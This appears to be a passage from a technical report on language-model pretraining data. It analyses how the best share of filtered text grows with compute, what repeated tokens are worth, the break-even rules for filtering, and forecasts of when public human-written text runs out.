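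Its developers trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC and on the whole pool, choosing the best model size for each budget. Up to about 10^21 operations, the top 3% was most likely to give the highest average score. Around 10^22 it was the top 10%, and beyond 10^23 the fitted curves favour the top 30%. The team summarised the trend as

best share (in percent) = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

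where C is the training compute in operations. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the best share grew more slowly, as 6 × 10^(−3) × C^0.14. The table gives the values from both formulas, which differ a little from the shares that the team actually tested.

| Training compute (operations) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |
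| 5 × 10^26 | 189%, which is impossible | 33% |

The two pools start at the same share but differ by a factor of two at 10^23. Nemotron-CC is more thoroughly deduplicated and includes rewritten pages, so more of it may be worth keeping.

Because of this trend, a strict filter's multiplier over a looser one falls as compute grows. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier of keeping 3% over keeping 10% is above 1 at 10^20 operations and below 1 at 10^22. The same reasoning applies to a filter's multiplier over the whole pool, but only at larger scales. Once the best share reaches 100%, no filter has a multiplier above 1 over unfiltered text. Under the formulas, this happens at about 4 × 10^25 operations for Nemotron-CC and near 10^30 for DCLM-RefinedWeb. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because the developers chose a power law for its simplicity and its fit to the range they observed, and they say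 another curve might work better where the best share approaches 100%.

Model size seems to matter more than the number of tokens. When the team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened training, the best share of Nemotron-CC grew as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. It rose from 3% to 10% but did not reach 30% below 10^24 operations. In compute-optimal training, model size and token count both grow as the square root of compute, so tokens account for roughly 0.07 of the compute exponent of 0.25 and model size for the remaining 0.18. By this estimate, a tenfold larger model raises the best share by a factor of 2.3, and tenfold more tokens raise it by a factor of 1.35. Mohri and colleagues found something similar with repeated text, where unfiltered data overtook filtered data only in sufficiently large models.

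This may also explain why the seven leads were consistent with constant multipliers. Those runs all used one model size, and at that size the best share stayed close to the 10% that most of the filters kept. The slower trend is also the better guide for many production models, because developers often train models of moderate size for far longer than is compute-optimal.

Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 120 billion tokens, varying the share of data that a quality classifier kept, and found no clear pattern after allowing for noise. They attribute the disagreement to BETR's reliance on extrapolation. That criticism applies to the step from 10% to 30%, which lies beyond the models used in the fits, but not to the earlier step from 3% to 10%. Their largest run used about 9 × 10^20 operations. The BETR formula gives a best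 share of Nemotron-CC of 4% at 10^20 operations and 7% at 9 × 10^20. Noisy benchmarks could easily hide a difference that small. Nait Saada and colleagues also used a different data pool and different filters.

### How Reflection AI chose its filter

The developer of a production model has to choose a data filter before testing it at full scale is possible. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose a filter for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. The company pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens.

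The team tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, keeping tokens per active parameter constant. At each size, it calculated a compute multiplier by fitting a power law to the baseline's losses and inverting it, much as Kotha and Liang did for tokens. The team treated changes of less than 5% as noise and accepted a proposal only if it helped reliably across sizes and didn't harm stability or benchmark scores.

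Small runs would normally use only fresh text, whereas the production run repeats some sources many times. The team therefore shrank the available data in proportion to the length of each run, so that small models repeated each source about as often as Beam would. Otherwise, a strict filter could look better on the ladder than in production.

Reflection AI first compared classifiers by using each one to sort the same English web text into quality tiers. Models were then trained on the better tiers more often, with the same schedule for every classifier. Reflection AI's own classifier had a multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's fastText classifier, averaged over the ladder and measured by loss on general web text. This is smaller than BETR's 1.8 and 2.5 over DCLM's filter, but those figures were measured on benchmarks that BETR had targeted.

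The team then tested how much text to keep by dividing it into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens and training models on different numbers of the top tiers, sampled evenly. The best choice was the top three tiers (15%) at the smallest scale and the top six (30%) at the largest. Because the production run would be much longer than any of these tests, the team chose the top nine, or 45%. It also repeated the best tiers more often than the others, up to about twice, which raised compute efficiency by roughly 10% over even sampling.

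The jump to 45% roughly matches the ladder's own trend. If the test covered the whole ladder, the best share doubled as compute grew about 400-fold, an exponent of 0.12, which is close to the 0.14 for DCLM-RefinedWeb. Extending the trend from 6 billion to 23.4 billion active parameters, about 15 times the compute, gives a best share of 41%.

Beam's filtering is also stricter overall than its classifier's 45% retention rate, because earlier steps had already removed most of the text. Deduplication cut 101 trillion tokens of English web text to 47 trillion, and heuristic rules cut these to 14.9 trillion. The classifier kept 6.7 trillion, under 7% of the starting amount.

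Beam matched the performance Reflection AI had predicted from the ladder, so the loss curve for the chosen recipe extrapolated well. This result does not show that the 1.35 multiplier held at full scale, because the company did not train a second Beam on data filtered with DCLM's classifier. The 1.35 is also an average over the ladder, so the multiplier could rise or fall with model size.

### From test runs to the largest training runs

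In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues estimated that pretraining the largest models takes about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table compares this with the largest runs in the studies above. The figures for Beam are calculated from its parameter and token counts, assuming the ladder used the same number of tokens per active parameter as the production run.

| Runs | Compute (operations) | How many times less than 5 × 10^26 |
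|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, 1-billion-parameter models | 7 × 10^20 | 700,000 |
| DCLM, matched runs on 276 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10^22 | 45,000 |
| BETR, matched runs on 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Beam, largest test models (at most) | 2 × 10^23 | 2,300 |
| Beam, production run (one dataset only) | 3 × 10^24 | 150 |

When extrapolating this far, even a slow decline in the multiplier is enough to change the conclusion. DCLM-Baseline's compute multiplier of 2.6 over its unfiltered pool is an average for budgets up to about 10^22 operations. Suppose it is still 2.6 at 10^22 operations and then falls by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 5 × 10^26 operations, it would be 1.5. If it fell by 18% each time, it would be about 1, and the filter would save no compute.

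The published averages are consistent with a drift of either size. Over a tenfold range of compute, the slower drift would lower the multiplier only from 2.6 to about 2.3, and the BETR study could not distinguish even 3.9 from 2.4 in its longest runs. The gap between the measured runs and the largest training runs may also grow, since Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of runs of 10^29 operations by 2030.

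## Does filtering leave more usable text or less?

Filtering usually leaves less usable text. The best-measured filters discard about nine tenths of a pool and make each remaining token worth roughly two to five unfiltered ones, so one pass over the filtered text is worth a quarter to a half as much as one pass over the whole pool. Repeating the filtered text can more than make up the difference in training runs of today's length. With enough compute, the unfiltered pool is better because a developer can repeat it too.

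### The break-even rule

Suppose that a filter keeps a share f of a pool of P tokens, and that each kept token is worth m pool tokens. One pass over the kept text is then worth f × m × P pool tokens, so filtering adds to the supply only if

m > 1/f

The benchmark-targeted filter (BETR) from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* keeps the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb, or 2.4 trillion of its 24 trillion tokens, so each kept token must be worth 10 unfiltered tokens to match the full pool. BETR's multiplier averages 4.7 over ten benchmarks, which makes the kept text worth 11.3 trillion unfiltered tokens, less than half the pool. The 4.7 is a compute multiplier, though. Rougher token multipliers of 6.3 to 8.8, from runs at a fixed model size, would raise the value to between 15 and 21 trillion tokens, still less than the full pool.

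| Filter | Share kept | Multiplier needed | Multiplier measured | Value of one pass, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten test benchmarks | 10% | 10 | 4.7 | 47% |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 10% | 10 | 3.1 | 31% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 10% | 10 | 2.6 | 26% |
| FineWeb-Edu, from FineWeb | 8.7% | 11.5 | At least 9.2, on MMLU only | At least 80% |

FineWeb-Edu comes closest to breaking even, and may do so on MMLU, where its multiplier of 9.2 is a lower bound. On ordinary web pages its multiplier is below 1, so filtering loses more than nine tenths of the usable text. BETR has a multiplier of 17.9 on the school science questions of ARC-Easy, so a developer who cared only about those questions would have more usable text after filtering.

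If token values add up, the rule also implies that an average discarded token is worth (1 − f × m) / (1 − f) pool tokens. This is 0.6 for BETR and 0.8 for DCLM-Baseline. Filtering leaves the supply of usable text unchanged when the removed text is worth nothing, and increases it only when that text is harmful.

Junk text seems to do little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues added junk to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, using either web documents with their words shuffled or strings of invented words. Both kinds made a 15-million-parameter model worse. A 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss when trained on most of the mixtures containing shuffled documents than when trained on the sample alone, apparently because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Models learned almost nothing from the invented words, but the damage shrank as models grew.

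False statements could do more lasting damage. To see how common they are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. The check was small, used subjects with rare keywords, and doesn't cover topics the web often gets wrong.

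Token counts also overstate how much text a strict filter leaves. Su and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are unique, and 1.0 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. The rest are near-copies. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that filters are more likely to keep pages with many copies on the web. A filter therefore keeps a share of the pool's unique text smaller than f, and needs a multiplier larger than 1/f.

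Short experiments hide this problem, because a small random sample of a dataset contains few copies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens sampled at random from DCLM-Baseline scored 44.4 on Core, DCLM's average over 22 tasks. The score fell to 34.1 when Fang and colleagues used a sample with the same proportion of copies as the full dataset. The BETR team fitted its multipliers to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, which probably resemble the run on randomly sampled tokens.

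### What a repeated token is worth

If text is scarce, a developer can go through it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* assumes that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. The values of successive passes then form a geometric series, and their sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions (passes minus one), and D′ the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect. R* sets how slowly repeated tokens lose value. A fit to 182 training runs, with models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters, gave an R* of 15.4.

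Four passes over the same text include three repetitions, which are worth 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 2.73 passes over fresh text. Adding the first pass brings the total to 3.73. Ten passes are worth 7.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

The paper's best-known result is that up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after training on 178 billion fresh tokens. But a small difference in loss can correspond to many tokens. By the paper's scaling constants, the repeated run did about as well as a run on 147 billion fresh tokens, which is 3.3 times the 44 billion tokens it repeated.

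Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text, and trained the same models once on different amounts of fresh text. They then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Averaged over all repeats, the value fell to half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

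The older formula puts that halfway point at about 25 passes. Under it, five passes are worth 4.5 fresh ones, whereas with a halfway point of five they are worth 3. The formula also cannot account for repetition making a model worse. Of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a suitable comparison, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise found that such formulas predict too low a loss after many passes, and proposed adding an overfitting penalty that grows faster with each pass.

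Chai and Xiong probably overstate the damage for a well-tuned run. They trained without weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Their models are also far smaller than production ones.

None of this shows that good text loses value faster than bad text when repeated. Fang and colleagues repeated C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline and found that all three lost value at similar rates. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the difference depended on how predictable the text was. After 16 passes, loss on computer code had risen well above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen.

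### Repeating the filtered text or reading the whole pool

A developer with unlimited compute could repeat either dataset until further passes added nothing. Under the effective-data formula, the filtered text would then be worth f × m × P × (1 + R*) and the unfiltered pool P × (1 + R*), so the break-even rule applies again. With less compute, the filtered text has an advantage because its first few passes add so much.

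The table applies the formula to BETR and its 24-trillion-token pool, using 4.7 throughout. "Slow decay" uses the fitted R* of 15.4. "Fast decay" uses an R* of 2.5, which makes five passes worth three fresh ones. The last four columns give the value of each run in trillions of fresh pool tokens.

| Training tokens | Passes over the filtered text | Filtered, slow decay | Pool, slow decay | Filtered, fast decay | Pool, fast decay |
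|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion | 1 | 11 | 2.4 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 24 trillion | 10 | 88 | 24 | 39 | 24 |
| 96 trillion | 40 | 171 | 89 | 39 | 66 |
| 240 trillion | 100 | 185 | 188 | 39 | 82 |

The pool overtakes the filtered text at about 235 trillion training tokens with slow decay and at about 42 trillion with fast decay. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, and at that length the filtered text would still be ahead in both cases. The calculation overstates the filter's advantage, though, because strict filters seem to lose part of their advantage as models grow.

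Fang and colleagues ran the experiment in the table's second row with a different filter. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, the dataset it was selected from, which is ten times larger. The filtered text scored higher on Core across the compute budgets they tested, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. If DCLM-Baseline's multiplier is 2.6, the ten passes must have been worth at least 3.8 passes over fresh data, which requires an R* of about 3 or more. That is just above the fast rate in the table, although the 2.6 comes from different benchmarks.

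The result depended on weight decay. At the largest size, ten passes scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double that, compared with 55.0 for a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes.

They also found that repeating filtered text did less harm when the model was small relative to the amount of training. From a fit, Chai and Xiong estimate the extra loss from repetition, compared with an equally long run on fresh text, as 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of repetitions times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. For ten passes over a tenth of the text, the extra loss is about 0.10 bits per byte at 20 training tokens per parameter and 0.006 at 300. Developers who train a modest model for a very long time, as many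 do, can therefore use a stricter filter.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) extends the finding to German, where text is scarcer. Models trained for well over four passes on a densely informative subset stayed ahead of models trained only on random text without repetition. When training on the subset doubled from 100 to 200 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model gained 2.08 points, more than twice the gain of a 350-million-parameter model. According to the paper, this suggests that larger models can benefit from more repetition.

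Chai and Xiong found the opposite with a fixed billion tokens of English. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. The German models may not yet have reached the point where more passes hurt, and larger models tend to gain more from longer training anyway.

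Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with only one pass over RefinedWeb. They warn that if text were much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues tested that situation by repeating both the filtered text and the pool, with weight decay tuned for each model.

The filters were applied to raw Common Crawl, so some of them should have broken even fairly easily. The mildest, which required at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with", kept 50% of the tokens, so each kept token had to be worth only 2 unfiltered ones to break even. A filter for English kept 28% and needed a multiplier of 3.5, while the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1% and needed 48. In the larger models, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, so none of the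 filters broke even. The test text should have favoured the filters, because it came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written Cosmopedia, which are much cleaner than raw Common Crawl.

Larger unfiltered pools needed more passes to overtake their RefinedWeb versions. For a model with 1 billion parameters, a 670-million-token pool did so after about one pass over the pool, a 2-billion-token pool after three and a 10-billion-token pool after ten. This agrees with the results of Fang and colleagues, who compared larger datasets and stopped after one pass over the unfiltered one.

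Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both times estimated the crossover with RefinedWeb at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs. One method assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at that budget implies a 17-trillion-parameter model and about 42 passes over the pool. The other assumes four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the methods provides limited reassurance because both model sizes are far outside the tested range of 80 million to a few billion parameters. The estimate also applies only to the comparison with RefinedWeb, not to every filter.

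### The same trade-off in image-text models

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* studied the tradeoff between data quality and quantity in models that learn to match images with captions. The pool had 128 million image-caption pairs, and a widely used filter kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. By then, the filtered data had been repeated about 35 times and the unfiltered pool 3.5 times.

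The paper explains the reversal with a separate curve for each tier of quality. Error falls with the number of examples n as a × n^b + d, where d is the error that remains after unlimited training and b is negative. A better tier has a b further from zero, so each example teaches more. With repetition b shrinks towards zero:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the number of repetitions that halves b. Initially, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes over the best tenth, another pass improved the model less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth.

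The paper used the curves for single tiers to predict results for mixtures of tiers, without training on those mixtures. The best cut-off for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, depended on the budget. It was the top 10% of the pool up to 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

The best data lost its lead because there was so little of it, not because it wore out unusually fast. Its τ was longer than the worst tier's. That reasoning also applies to text, where Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal, but the numbers do not. An image-text model learns by comparing each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool. The paper notes that with a pool ten times larger, the reversal could come much later than 40 passes.

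### Keeping more of the good text

The simplest compromise between a strict filter and the whole pool is to loosen the cut-off for longer runs. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would need 24 passes over it. Keeping the top 30% reduces that to eight.

Another option is to repeat the best text more often than the rest. Reflection AI did this with whole quality tiers and improved compute efficiency by about 10%. Fang and colleagues instead varied repetition by document. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, drawn from a 280-billion-token subset of DCLM-Baseline with the same share of duplicates as the full dataset. Including the best documents about three times each gave a Core score of 40.4. Letting the number of copies rise with the quality score, up to five, gave 41.2. When they could draw on all 3.8 trillion tokens,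 single copies of the best documents did just as well as multiple copies, so unequal repetition helps mainly when text is scarce.

The extra copies work better when they are spread out. Chai and Xiong found that reading each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with the same number of widely spaced passes. For the same total, repeating a few documents many times also led to a slightly higher loss than repeating many documents a few times.

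Su and colleagues tried to find more good text. They compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with DCLM's on one crawl and found that only 10% of the documents selected by either were selected by both. A single classifier therefore misses much of what another would keep. For Nemotron-CC, they scored every page with three classifiers and used the highest rating. This classed 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and so lowered the multiplier needed to break even to 4. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.4% on ten benchmarks when trained on the combined selection, and 58.0% to 58.4% when trained on a single classifier's selection.

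Nemotron-CC recovered more text by changing the earlier steps. Rule-based filters had been discarding 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated high quality, so Nemotron-CC applied those filters only to lower-quality pages. Switching to a different program for extracting text from web pages yielded 29% more high-quality tokens. The dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of human text, more than four times as many as DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 57.8% on benchmarks with Nemotron-CC and 57.0% with DCLM-Baseline. The value per token is about the same, so the larger dataset adds far more to the supply of usable text than a stricter filter could.

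Su and colleagues' dataset also includes rewritten text, and using it in place of some repeats of good pages can raise scores slightly. To test the whole approach, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from a weighted version of the dataset. The model averaged 64.7%, against 64.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result shows that the dataset can support a long training run, but because the two recipes differ, it doesn't show how much the extra unique text contributed.

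*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* recommends filtering only noisy datasets and adding other text. The researchers replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code and saw no decline in performance on 19 natural-language tasks. They estimate that doubling the text with code and training on it four times should be about as good as having eight times the original amount of unique text, though their formula gives 7.5 times.

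The training method also changes how much a developer can get out of repeated text. The largest system in *q0* used 960 passes over 100 million tokens to train a group of models and combined their predictions. The reference recipe would have needed 1.29 billion fresh tokens to reach the same loss. A single model trained in the usual way stops improving much sooner, so an R* measured with one recipe may be too low for another.

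## Can quality replace quantity in forecasts of when text runs out?

Quality can replace quantity only for a short time. The amount of text that developers train on has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a filter that doubled the value of every token would postpone the date when text runs out by about nine months. A tenfold gain would postpone it by two and a half years. The gain still available is probably well below tenfold, because developers already filter their text and the forecasts account for that.

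### How Epoch AI counts the stock

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the "effective stock" of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The count starts with the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues then adjust this raw stock for quality and repetition. The table follows the calculation using the geometric midpoint of each range, which the paper does not give.

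| Step | Range used | Middle | Basis | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text on the indexed web | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 510 trillion | Size of Google's index, Common Crawl pages | 510 trillion |
| Quality | Keep 10% to 40% | 20% | Two filtering studies from 2023 | 102 trillion |
| Repetition | Multiply by 3 to 5 | 3.9 | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 395 trillion |

The two adjustments nearly cancel out, and the result matches the paper's figure of 400 trillion tokens for the stock at the time of full use. The headline figure is somewhat lower, at 300 trillion.

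For repetition, the team took a range of 3 to 15 from the earlier study and lowered the top to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. The quality range, which draws on two studies, has a weaker basis. RefinedWeb removed about 30% of its text by filtering, and Marion and colleagues got their best results after discarding half of a deduplicated web dataset. Taken literally, these results support keeping 50% to 70% of deduplicated text. The lower bound of 10% matches Marion's dataset only when measured against the original crawl, before the earlier cleaning steps. The team's range may therefore allow for duplicates in the raw stock, although the paper describes it as a share of deduplicated text.

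"Effective" has a narrower meaning in Villalobos and colleagues' forecast than in an effective-token multiplier. They count each rejected token as zero and each kept token as one, then add credit for repeated training on the kept tokens. Tokens from a physics textbook and a passable forum post therefore count equally if both pass the filter.

The paper deliberately leaves out such a bonus. It calls data selection unpromising because the gains "tend to be modest". It cites one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Later experiments found larger gains, including compute multipliers of 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 for benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), both relative to the same lightly filtered pool.

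### Demand since 2024

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. The first extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, reports the rate as about 2.5. The second projection starts from expected computing budgets and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so that

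D = √(20 × C / 6)

where C is the training compute in operations. At 5 × 10^28 operations, D is about 400 trillion tokens, which is where demand meets the stock.

Epoch AI's estimate of the stock has not changed much since. Its 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, gives 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and estimates that training sets grow 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a training run could use up the public human text before 2030. But Epoch AI also expects growth in human-written data to slow as developers spend more compute on reasoning training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. It estimates that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of human-written tokens for this stage, from which it generated trillions. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counts images, audio and video, and estimates the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens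 by 2030.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, putting high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describing training sets as approaching that limit. Epoch AI also estimated 10 trillion in 2022, but its 2024 team raised the figure after finding that carefully filtered web text could match books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as high quality. DCLM-Baseline's full procedure kept 2.1% of a Common Crawl sample, and at that rate the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens would shrink to about 11 trillion.

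Several developers have disclosed how much text they used. The figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's table of training sets.

| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 (text and images) | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
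| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion |

DeepSeek says only that it trained its V4 models on "more than 32T" tokens, while The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 32 trillion for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger.

If training sets had kept growing 2.5 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached 38 trillion by April 2025, and Qwen3 came close to that. They would have reached 94 trillion by April 2026, but Beam used 23.8 trillion, about 8% of Epoch AI's estimated stock of text. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is hard to reconcile with the 23 trillion listed for a smaller model released on the same day.

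The levelling off may have happened because better text reduced the need for more of it. It could also be due to a shift of compute towards reasoning training, or to the limited budgets of the companies that publish these numbers. The developers of the strongest models mostly don't publish them, and their runs may be larger. For the 5 × 10^26 operations that Mohri and colleagues attribute to the largest runs, the formula above gives 41 trillion tokens. If demand grew 2.5 times a year from there, starting in May 2026, it would reach 300 trillion in mid-2028, close to the original median.

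### Two places to put a multiplier

Text runs out when demand equals supply. If demand is now D₀ tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock of S tokens after t years, where

D₀ × g^t = S

A multiplier m can be applied to either supply or demand. If each curated token counts as m ordinary ones, the stock becomes m × S. If a model instead needs 1/m as many tokens, demand becomes D₀/m. Both changes lead to the same equation, g^t = m × S / D₀.

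Applying m to both supply and demand counts the gain twice. If m is 4.7, an analyst can either count the stock of 300 trillion tokens as 1,410 trillion ordinary tokens or reduce a model's requirement from 300 trillion ordinary tokens to 64 trillion curated ones. Comparing 1,410 trillion with 64 trillion credits the filter with a factor of 22 instead of 4.7. This mistake is easy to make when supply and demand come from different forecasts. For example, an analyst might raise the stock to reflect better filtering and then lower demand using a trend in training efficiency that already includes better data.

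A multiplier's effect on the forecast also depends on how much text its filter discards. Epoch AI's stock resembles DCLM-RefinedWeb, which holds about 10% of the tokens in its original crawl, the bottom of the quality range. DCLM-Baseline and BETR each keep a tenth of that pool. By the break-even rule, their datasets are worth 26% and 47% of the pool, so committing to either filter would make text run out sooner, by about 18 months for DCLM-Baseline and 10 months for BETR.

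No developer would keep so strict a filter once text became scarce. But to postpone the date text runs out, a technique has to make text more valuable without discarding most of it. Mixing in rewritten text can do this. It gave multipliers of roughly 1.5 to 3 over filtered baselines, equivalent to a delay of 5 to 14 months. Reflection AI's gain of about 10% from repeating the best text more often would add about five weeks.

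### How long a multiplier delays the date

Solving the equation for t with and without the multiplier, then subtracting, gives

delay = ln(m) / ln(g)

The stock and current demand cancel out, so the delay is the same whether the stock is 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion. The table uses three annual growth rates: Epoch AI's lower bound, the usual figure of 2.5 times, and the 3.7 times given on Epoch AI's page on training sets.

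| Multiplier | Where it was measured | Delay in years if demand grows 1.9 times a year | 2.5 times | 3.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Reflection AI's classifier over DCLM's | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Illustration | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | BETR over DCLM's filter on Nemotron-CC | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4.7 | BETR over unfiltered text | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Illustration | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

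The formula fits an earlier revision of Epoch AI's forecast reasonably well. Between 2022 and 2024, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the stock of text by a factor of about 5 for filtered web text and 2 to 5 for repetition, or 10 to 25 in total. According to the formula, this should have delayed the date when text runs out by 2.5 to 3.5 years. The forecast moved four years, from 2024 to 2028.

The most important assumption behind the delays in the table is that the multiplier measures an improvement over the text developers already use. The training sets behind the demand trend had already been filtered, Llama 3's with a classifier. A developer who already uses a filter like DCLM's can't gain another factor of 4.7, because that multiplier is relative to unfiltered text. The relevant rows are the gains over DCLM's filter, 1.35 and 2.5, which give delays of four months and one year. Even the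 2.5 is probably too high for general use, because BETR targeted the tests used to measure it.

The formula also needs a multiplier on tokens, but most of the measured figures are multipliers on compute, and converting them depends on how developers use the savings. BETR left the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost unchanged, so a developer who used it to cut compute by a factor of 4.7 would shrink both the model and the dataset by a factor of √4.7, or about 2.2, for a delay of 10 months. A developer who used the same filter but kept the model at 7 billion parameters could cut tokens by a factor of 6.3 to 8.8, for a delay of 2.0 to 2.4 years.

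Developers who get better text may not use fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's second projection, the number of training tokens depends only on the computing budget. If developers still spend the whole budget, they will train better models on just as many tokens, and text will run out on the same date. The formula gives a delay only if developers aim for the same capability they would otherwise have reached and use better text to reach it with fewer tokens.

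Other choices can easily outweigh the saving, especially training small models for longer than is compute-optimal. According to Villalobos and colleagues, using 5 times the usual number of tokens per parameter means the stock of text is fully used about a year earlier. With a fixed compute budget, this takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which would cancel a multiplier of 2.2. Using 100 times the usual number takes 10 times as much text, which would cancel a multiplier of 10, and moves the date of full use from 2028 to 2025.

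Uncertainty about the size of the text stock affects the forecast about as much as data quality does. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last 2.5 years longer than one of 100 trillion, and no multiplier yet measured relative to well-filtered text would add that much time.

Progress could continue after the date of full use if developers kept the dataset fixed and enlarged their models. In a simple calculation using the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could help as much as up to 100 times more compute in normal scaling before the gains levelled off. If compute grows fourfold each year, as in O'Brien's report, those gains would last about 3.3 years.

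### The case that quality gains compound

The delay formula treats the improvement as a single event. If text instead became q times more valuable every year, the number of tokens needed would grow by only g/q a year, and the stock would last

t = ln(S / D₀) / ln(g / q)

years. With demand starting at 33 trillion tokens and a stock of 300 trillion, that is 2.4 years without any gain in quality. An annual gain of 15% extends it to 2.8 years, and one of 51% extends it to 4.4. If q reached 2.5, text would never run out.

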